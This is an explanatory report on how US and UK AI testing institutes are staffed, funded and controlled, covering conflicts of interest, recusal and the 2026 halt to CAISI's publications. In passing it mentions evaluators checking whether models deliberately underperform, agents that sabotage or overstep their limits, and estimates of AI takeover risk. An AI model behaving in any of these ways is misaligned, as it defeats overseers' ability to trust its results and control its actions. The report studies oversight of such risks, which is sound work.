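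Some people join the government for a fixed term. The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office launched in December 2025, is hiring 1,000 engineers and other specialists for two years to improve the government's AI infrastructure. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* that companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia can nominate their own employees and have agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards. The scheme serves the whole federal government, not the testing centre in particular.

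Short terms bring in people with recent experience, but they also mean that a testing team spends more time training new staff. If an evaluator needs six months to learn the institute's tools and methods, a two-year post leaves only 18 months of fully productive work before the institute has to train a replacement.

A secondment lets someone work in government while another organisation still employs them. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Benjamin Buchanan moved this way from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, to the White House in 2021 or 2022. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

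Advisers may serve for even less time. American law allows a "special government employee" to work for up to 130 days, not necessarily in a row. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, reached that limit in March 2026 and became co-chair of a presidential council on science and technology, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.

A government can also buy expertise without hiring anyone, as the EU AI Office does through its contract with METR. This is quicker than recruitment, and METR's staff keep their jobs and remain independent of officials. But much of what they know stays at METR when the contract ends.

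### Pay, place and citizenship

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that people who can test models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource after access to the models. These people increasingly work for companies, which pay more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest "scholarship-for-service" schemes, in which the government pays for a student's education in return for some years of work. American intelligence agencies have a similar scheme to cope with the same pay gap.

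The American centre has lost staff and has little money to compete for researchers. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

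The US government's AI standards body can employ only US citizens, which rules out foreign researchers even if they already work for an American AI company. Most of its work is in person, at offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. A researcher at OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could therefore join the government without moving house, and could easily go back. Independent evaluators also want to be in the city, and Apollo Research opened an office there in 2026.

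Security clearance matters less than it might, because the centre leads mainly unclassified tests. Evaluators may still need secret information about what hostile states or criminals are trying to do. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group of cleared people inside the intelligence agencies should use this information to help improve the tests, but not write them. Most evaluators could then work without a clearance.

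### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano has worked for a company, for nonprofits and for the US government. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it towards the kind they prefer. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to study alignment theory. ARC also started ARC Evals, a team that tested companies' models from outside and later became METR.

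On 16 April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* also lists four other appointments. Christiano's job was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) adds that he would contribute to guidance on running such tests and reducing the risks they revealed.

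Christiano had been a board member and technical adviser at METR. METR's *Paul Christiano* describes him as "no longer affiliated" but gives no date. It also says he runs ARC, although ARC's lists of researchers, officers and board members no longer include him. His departure date from METR matters because METR commented on NIST's draft misuse guidance in September 2024, when he was working at the institute responsible for the draft. If he was still on METR's board then, he had a role at both the organisation giving the advice and the one receiving it.

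In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the business itself. He remained in government while holding these positions. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI and said he would step back from all OpenAI matters there, and from all evaluations of models. This meant he could not take part in the government tests he had previously run, at least while he helped to oversee OpenAI.

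### The dispute at NIST

Shortly before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. It cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. One said that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff. Raimondo reportedly made the appointment directly, although the post wasn't political.

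The employees reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and longtermism gives great weight to humanity's distant future. Many people in both movements worry that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Critics of effective altruism also say that its attention to extinction draws effort away from harms that people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

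Some members of Congress were already suspicious of these connections. In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties had criticised NIST for not announcing a competitive process for research grants connected with the new institute. They were concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a research organisation with links to effective altruism.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's qualifications. He pointed out that President Biden's executive order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. But he understood why NIST scientists were nervous about building a testing programme for risks that were still hypothetical. He said the Commerce Department had to make sure that appointments were consistent with NIST's methods, and that losing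 its best scientists over one appointment would be a shame.

It's hard to tell how widespread the opposition was. Two sources can establish that some people objected, but not how many colleagues agreed with them, and VentureBeat reported only threats of resignation. The worry was reasonable, because NIST's reputation depends on measurements that people trust whatever their politics. A scientist could respect Christiano's work and still think that a well-known advocate of one view would make that trust harder to maintain.

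### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Others in the government objected because of Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk.

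The Washington Post reported that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the report, whose sources spoke anonymously about private conversations. They said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic and that some senior White House figures hadn't known in advance that he had been selected. One said that Burns had been asked to resign that afternoon.

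The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not mention Anthropic.

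The two accounts conflict less on timing than they seem to, since a new employee can still be in onboarding four days after starting work. They differ on who made the decision and why. The Post's explanation fits the public quarrel with Anthropic but relies on anonymous sources. An official backs the department's account, which gives no reason for the decision.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said Burns had obviously lost the post because of his association with Anthropic, after giving up valuable stock in the company and moving across the country. If the Post and Ball are right, the White House objected to ties with Anthropic rather than to industry ties in general. Four months earlier, the administration had invited OpenAI, Google and other companies to nominate staff for the Tech Force.

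Burns's removal could also discourage others from applying. A researcher considering leaving a company now has to weigh the chance of losing a government job within a week, as well as the lower pay. MeriTalk reported that Fall himself resigned after three months.

### Moves in Britain and out of government

UK AISI also hired from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had led a governance team at OpenAI. Irving has since left to help found Resolution. Two other early members of UK AISI helped write the EU's Code of Practice.

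Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote the 2018 paper on debate. By the spring of 2024, Irving had a senior post at the British institute, Christiano had one at the American institute, and Amodei led Anthropic, whose models both institutes would test that year.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 after about a year. She had overseen the institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). She later joined Anthropic.

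Elham Tabassi, the institute's first chief technology officer and later NIST's chief AI adviser, now directs the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Her co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. Both can now criticise government and industry more openly than an official could.

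People also move from independent groups into state government. Michael Chen worked on policy at METR and is now AI science adviser to the emergency services office of California's governor. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he advises senior officials on serious AI incidents and on the dangers of AI that companies use internally, including sabotage by AI agents.

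All of these people are prominent, and most reached senior posts. Their careers show that the routes exist, but not how many junior staff take them or how long they usually stay. People who change jobs also attract more attention than an engineer who spends ten years at NIST.

### What people bring with them

When researchers move, they most visibly bring their methods with them. Irving took his work on debate to the British institute and then to Resolution. Christiano helped start independent testing of AI companies' models before he designed tests for the US institute. Both governments gained someone who had spent years on a method and knew which versions of it had already failed.

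Organizations can share test tasks without hiring anyone, as when UK AISI adapted some of METR's. But a written task can leave out much of what an evaluator learns from watching dozens of models attempt it, such as where they usually get stuck, which shortcuts they find and whether an odd score probably means a software fault. An institute can learn this faster from a former evaluator than from files.

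Evaluators also move from institutes to AI companies, which could cause problems. They will still remember what an institute's private tests cover and what kind of behaviour it looks for, so they could help their new employer prepare without disclosing any questions.

The contacts researchers bring to a new job are harder to trace than the methods they bring. An official who knows a company's safety team personally may find out about a new model earlier or get a technical question answered in an hour. Such relationships are especially useful when access is voluntary, but they can make publishing a harsh result about the company more awkward.

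Chen's job suggests that researchers can also carry priorities from one organization to another. The subjects he now covers for California include sabotage by agents and the automation of AI research, two of METR's main interests. But California may have hired him because it already wanted advice on them.

Researchers also carry priorities out of government, as Tabassi's article shows. She and her co-authors complain that AI test results come without stated uncertainty and that a certificate goes out of date when a model changes. Those are a measurement agency's concerns, and NIST also points out the missing error bars in its own guidance. Tabassi has taken these concerns to a think tank, where they may influence the design of a new regulator.

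### Skill or shared assumptions?

The case for hiring people with ties to AI companies or safety nonprofits is mainly practical. Very few people have tried to bring out a model's best performance at hacking, or to work out whether it is deliberately doing badly. A government that refused to employ them would have to train its own evaluators. In the meantime it would rely on companies' tests of their own products, which the institutes were meant to change.

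Unlike the newcomers, NIST's scientists knew how to check whether a test measures what it is meant to and how much a result might vary by chance. A good evaluation needs both. In 2024, Kaushik advised doing the new work in a way that used NIST's strengths, and the later guidance on benchmark statistics did so.

Critics object that the newcomers share a set of beliefs about which AI risks matter most. They also object that the newcomers, or the people who fund them, have an interest in particular companies.

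Christiano's arrival at NIST does not seem to have brought his field's main concern, loss of control, into the agency's early guidance. Both drafts of AI 800-1 dealt only with deliberate misuse, and NIST published no advice on agents that act against their operators' wishes until October 2026. The executive order, and later the commerce secretary, had already directed the work towards national security, which left a new head of AI safety limited room to change it.

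Shared beliefs may affect how people test more than what they test. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they learned the same methods from the same colleagues and tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 20%. A second opinion from METR, UK AISI or Apollo Research is therefore less useful than it seems if the same people trained the staff of all three. Officials could reduce this problem by bringing in evaluators from other fields, such as aviation safety or medicine.

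Senator Ted Cruz made the second objection in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He argued that AI fellows on secondment might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were influencing the government from the inside. The Washington Examiner applied this argument to Buchanan. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. In government, Buchanan helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

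This chain of connections is long, and no link in it shows that a funder gave an instruction. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also points out that the Trump administration has used the same law to bring in AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. That may be the more serious worry, because when a wealthy donor funds many researchers who share a view, officials looking for an expert are more likely to find someone who holds it. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to a charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but this couldn't change which researchers his money had already supported.

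Researchers with ties to a company may still criticize it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the following year and said his appointment was not an endorsement of the company. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reported that Christiano's estimate had risen to about 10% by November, and that he said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft.

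Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that a board seat secures a researcher's support. They are a weaker answer to the first objection, because someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of an AI takeover within a year will probably judge an ambiguous test result differently from someone who thinks the chance is close to zero, even if both are honest.

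Evaluators may hope to work for the companies they evaluate. If government posts pay much less than companies do, and most people leave them after a couple of years, some evaluators will avoid annoying a likely employer. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a stable profession rather than "a waystation to frontier company employment". Better pay and longer careers would help more than warnings about ethics, because they would give evaluators less reason to leave.

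### Recusal and disclosure

US federal law bars officials from taking part in government decisions that would directly affect their own financial interests or those of their family or business partners. For example, an official who owns shares in an AI company shouldn't decide whether the government buys its products. If Burns had already given up his Anthropic stock, as Ball said, that removed the most obvious conflict of this kind. But according to the anonymous accounts, the White House was worried about his past employment, which he couldn't change.

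When a conflict of interest remains, the usual remedy is recusal, or stepping aside from a decision. Christiano agreed to stay out of every model evaluation, including those of OpenAI's competitors. This broad recusal makes sense because a low score for a rival could help OpenAI as much as a high score of its own. But it also means he can't help the centre with the work it hired him to do.

It's less clear how his recusal applies to guidance. NIST's advice on testing is for all developers, so it affects OpenAI without being about OpenAI in particular. A strict reading of "all OpenAI-related matters" would keep him out of most of the centre's work, while a loose one would let him help write advice that OpenAI has to consider. The Foundation stated the rule in one sentence at the end of its announcement and did not settle this.

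Recusal is also harder in a small organisation. An agency with 200 inspectors can reassign a case if one of them has a conflict of interest, but the centre may have only one person who understands a particular attack. If that person has a conflict, the centre must choose between using them anyway and using a less expert tester. A director's recusal raises a further problem, because the staff who take over the decision still report to the director.

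The personnel office promised to keep former company employees in the Tech Force out of purchasing decisions. The office's director, Scott Kupor, a former partner at a venture capital firm, told Rogelberg that he wouldn't dismiss the risk of conflicts, but thought some risk was worth taking to bring in people with different experience. Purchasing is the clearest case of a conflict, but a participant who helps choose how the government tests AI and hopes to return to one of the companies could also have one, even without signing a contract.

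Independent evaluators have written their own rules, and the two best known have made different choices about money:

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Refuses it, but accepts free use of their models | Charges a market rate for its work |
| Other money | Refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates |
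| Remaining conflicts | Promises to disclose them in its reports on companies | Removes staff with a financial interest from that evaluation |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out fees that depend on the result, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay for their own evaluations to banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. METR avoids that problem by relying on donors, though it still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

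METR's stated policy focuses on assessments of companies, but an evaluator can also have a conflict of interest when it assesses a government body. UK AISI helps fund METR and has agreed to let it review the transcripts from the institute's July 2026 incident. METR may be the best-qualified organisation for the job, and nothing suggests that it would be lenient. But readers of the review should know about the funding, just as they should if METR were assessing a company that funded it.

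None of these rules deals with shared beliefs, and it's hard to see how a recusal rule could. Officials can't ask every evaluator who worries about loss of control to step aside from testing for it, any more than a health agency could exclude every doctor who worries about smoking. But they can choose people with different views to design a test and check the results. Nguyen and colleagues propose something similar for a future American body, in which institutions that specialise in national security would carry out evaluations alongside others that defend civil rights. They also want funding from outside the industry for defining what counts as "safe". Companies would pay only for shared testing tools and could lend the technical staff to build them.

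## Who controls the tests and what is published

Recusal rules apply to individual evaluators, but ministers and presidents have more power over the results because they decide what an institute studies, how much it can spend, who runs it and whether the public sees its findings. The British and American governments both changed their institutes' direction in 2025, and the American government did so again in 2026.

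### New mandates in 2025

In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed one topic, bias, from its work. The research agenda it published that May kept most of the other topics and added crime.

In the United States, Howard Lutnick's statement of June 2025 changed CAISI's mandate as well as its name. IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments. In July, the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". IFP notes that the plan makes recommendations and doesn't legally bind agencies.

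The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members of Congress. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent broader shift from AI safety, including work on aligning AI with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The change wasn't complete, since CAISI still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a year after it dropped "safety" from its name.

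| | UK AISI, from February 2025 | CAISI and CAISSI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias | Safety as a stated aim |
| Kept | Hacking, dual-use science, manipulation, safeguards, loss of control | Hacking, biology, chemical weapons, guidance on testing |
| Added | Crime | Comparisons with rival countries' models, backdoors, censorship in Chinese models |

British ministers made their change in one public announcement. The Trump administration also announced its first change, but the public learned about some later ones from anonymous officials.

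### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Most of the order concerns cyber defence, but it also created a second system for testing advanced models and put other agencies in charge of it.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The three agencies had to consult NIST, through the commerce secretary, but the order doesn't list NIST among the bodies the director consults on that threshold. Until then, CAISI had led the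 government's unclassified hacking tests.

Developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is close to the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most outside tests.

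This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

The government soon showed that it could still block a model by other means. By early July it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but nobody had to act on the results. The decision came out of a contest between people close to the president, including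 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. Officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

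Some officials reportedly objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Earlier, in May, the Commerce Department had removed the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason, according to Transformer.

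Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, he welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help later researchers. He said they also help businesses avoid unsafe products, and gave the example of the security flaws CAISI had publicised in DeepSeek's models.

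### Fall's resignation

Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April, resigned in July. Axios reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become CAISI's acting director. Raman had taken office at NIST less than three weeks earlier. A Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

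Whether or not the official's explanation is true, the effect on CAISI was much the same. An acting director who also runs a whole agency has less time to argue with the White House over whether to publish a report.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the White House had removed both directors, why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna's claim that the White House ousted Fall conflicts with the department's account of a temporary appointment.

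Khanna also made the narrower complaint that CAISI had reportedly stopped including results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The Action Plan had called for that research, but its words "as appropriate" left officials free to withhold the results. The security argument for the wider halt doesn't explain this omission well, because it's hard to see how publishing evidence of Chinese censorship would help an attacker.

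### A new name and a voluntary accord

The order of 29 September, which led to the name CAISSI, changed the government's vocabulary more than its powers. "Super intelligence" covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to say whether it should replace the one in law. NIST had updated its AI page by the afternoon of 30 September.

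A new legal definition could matter more than the new name. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some systems might no longer be covered by laws that rely on the current one.

On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

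Independent audits could find problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer to ignore. But by November the administration hadn't said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

### Reporting to the White House

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

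Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that three senior CAISI officials were due to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters cited The Information, a technology news site, whose source was a White House official. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already shared control of CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

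By 8 November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

These accounts don't contradict NIST's statement that the centre reports to its director, because staff can formally report to one manager and take instructions from another. But an informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress to find out who decided to hold back a report, since no public document assigns that power to anyone.

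### What NIST went on publishing

NIST lists several publications that came out after the instruction reportedly given in early June, so ABC News's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | June or July 2026 | Open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | July 2026 | Model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
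| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After 14 August 2026 | Another model from Z.ai |
| Key practices for incidents | October 2026 | Guidance on agents that overstep their limits |
| Draft on uplift studies | November 2026 | Guidance on comparing people with and without AI |

The model reports are all about Chinese systems, and the other two publications are guidance. Most likely, the instruction covered only reports on American models, or officials made an exception for Chinese ones. The instruction probably hadn't expired, because the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both appeared before 1 August, the deadline for the new testing process that the pause was meant to allow for.

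NIST has rarely published reports on American models. Its incomplete list of model assessments includes one pre-release test, done jointly with the British institute before CAISI got its name, and the rest cover Chinese systems. Companies also have some control, because the centre needs their permission to test a model before release. Nguyen and colleagues say that companies grant this access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The Congressional Research Service adds that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. The centre can test open-weight Chinese models without such agreements.

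Even if the White House withdrew its instruction, the public might not see many more reports on American models, because the centre would also need agreements that allowed it to publish.

Developers sometimes reveal findings themselves. In 2025, OpenAI described the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. But Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, which it takes as a sign that UK AISI has been better at finding them. That may be right, since UK AISI has more staff. Another possibility is that CAISI found vulnerabilities that officials or the companies chose not to mention.

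### How much money the centre has

Published figures for the American centre's annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million, mainly because some include a loan. IFP reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which ended on 30 September. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to the regular funding gives about $15 million. ABC News's figure of $10 million leaves out the loan and is probably the better guide to the centre's continuing income.

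ABC News and Transformer roughly agree about UK AISI's budget and differ mainly over whether to count the American loan. ABC News puts the American budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which implies slightly under $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

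A budget can also steer research. For the 2027 financial year, the president asked Congress for $27 million for the centre, with $11 million for existing work and $16 million for expansion. The extra money would pay for rapid tests of advanced systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and studies of AI progress in the United States and abroad. IFP considers the request enough for only a limited version of the centre, and notes that officials prepared it before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

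### The case for secrecy

Some test results are dangerous to publish. A report that explained how to get round a model's safeguards, or which step of a biological attack the model helped with most, could help someone repeat what the testers did. UK AISI withheld its biology results in 2024 and doesn't publish all of its research aims.

A government that classified all its findings would also prevent other agencies, companies and researchers from using them or looking for mistakes. For example, CAISI and UK AISI gave different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the best models, and outsiders can compare the two methods because both institutes published them. If a few senior officials had seen only one of the estimates, they might have treated it as more certain than it was.

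Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings about its model, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They want officials to set these rules before the first sensitive result arrives, because governments tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

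Rules fixed in advance would also prevent officials from choosing which results to release. Suppose testers examine 100 models and find a serious flaw in 20. Deciding case by case, officials release 90% of the reports on the other 80 models but only 30% of the reports on the flawed ones. The public would see 72 reports of no serious flaw and 6 reports of one. Only about 8% of the published reports would describe a serious flaw, although testers found one in 20% of the models.

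The public would learn less under a complete halt, but would not be misled in this way. Selective release could also be unfair to careful developers. In the example, officials hold back 22 reports, 14 of which describe a serious flaw. Anyone who knew that officials released reports selectively would suspect any model whose report never appeared, including the 8 with no flaw.

In the United States, NIST publishes reports on weaknesses in Chinese models' safeguards but few comparable reports on American models, which many more of its readers probably use at work.

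### The case for moving closer to the White House

ABC News reports that critics of the new reporting line fear the White House could change or tone down findings to please the AI industry, but it gives no example of officials altering a report. Readers would find such changes hard to detect if the original was never published.

Supporters argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the decision-makers. The dispute over Mythos and Fable gives this argument some support, because CAISI had tested the technology but had little say in the outcome, which was decided by people with direct access to the president.

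UK AISI shows that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. According to Transformer, the institute seems to have more influence across government than CAISI does. In August 2026 UK AISI published a detailed account of its own failed test.

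Ministers could still stop UK AISI from publishing, because it is part of a government department and no law specifically protects it. For the American centre, the greater danger is probably White House control combined with a halt to publication, because outsiders then can't tell whether political pressure has affected the results.

### A larger centre with a legal mandate

One group of proposals would keep the American centre and strengthen it. IFP estimated in May 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan. About $25 million would go on developing tests and standards, $14 million on running tests and following AI progress, and another $14 million on hiring experts, sharing findings and working with industry and other countries. The remaining $32 million or so would cover support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads. In August,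 IFP repeated the figure and proposed that the centre advise senior officials directly.

Congress has considered two bills:

- **The AI Security and Innovation Act** would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.
- **The Great American AI Act**, still a draft, would authorise $100 million. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it inside the Commerce Department, where it would license private organisations to audit AI models.

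A legal mandate would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, and could help it recruit people who want a stable job. Transformer favours such a mandate. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long supported AI safety research.

More money, however, wouldn't give the centre the authority to make companies or other agencies follow its advice. Under the draft act, a leading developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As Transformer describes them, neither bill would require the centre to publish its findings, so the White House could issue another instruction like the one in June. Congress could address that by requiring an unclassified summary of every test within a set time, and an explanation to a committee when officials withhold one.

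There is also disagreement over which department should house the centre. It now sits in the Commerce Department, whose purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the State Department, the War Department or the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with national security. The War Department would bring military expertise but would probably publish less.

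The draft act is unlikely to pass in this Congress because most Democrats thought one of its provisions would override too many state laws. Even if it passed, Congress would have to approve the $100 million separately.

IFP also suggests creating a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects more quickly than Congress would. But AI companies would then be giving money to an agency that tests their products, so the foundation would need strict rules to keep donors away from the tests.

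### A standards body paid for by the industry

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind that Bessent had helped develop.

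Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, it would be mandatory before a model's release in the United States. An industry-funded body could pay evaluators more than NIST can and wouldn't have to wait for Congress to set its budget.

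Nguyen and colleagues think the model could work, but only if its designers solve several problems. The clearest is that companies would pay for judgments on their own products. FINRA's rules require public representatives to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but the public representatives can develop conflicts of interest over time, so their majority may not keep the board independent.

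Secrecy would be a problem here too. An AI testing body would soon produce national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations have never done. It would also have access to every leading company's unreleased models, making it a prime target for spies. If the intelligence agencies took control to protect it, the public might learn no more than it does from CAISI. If they stayed out, the body might avoid the most dangerous tests, and the government might not learn of a new capability until an enemy used it.

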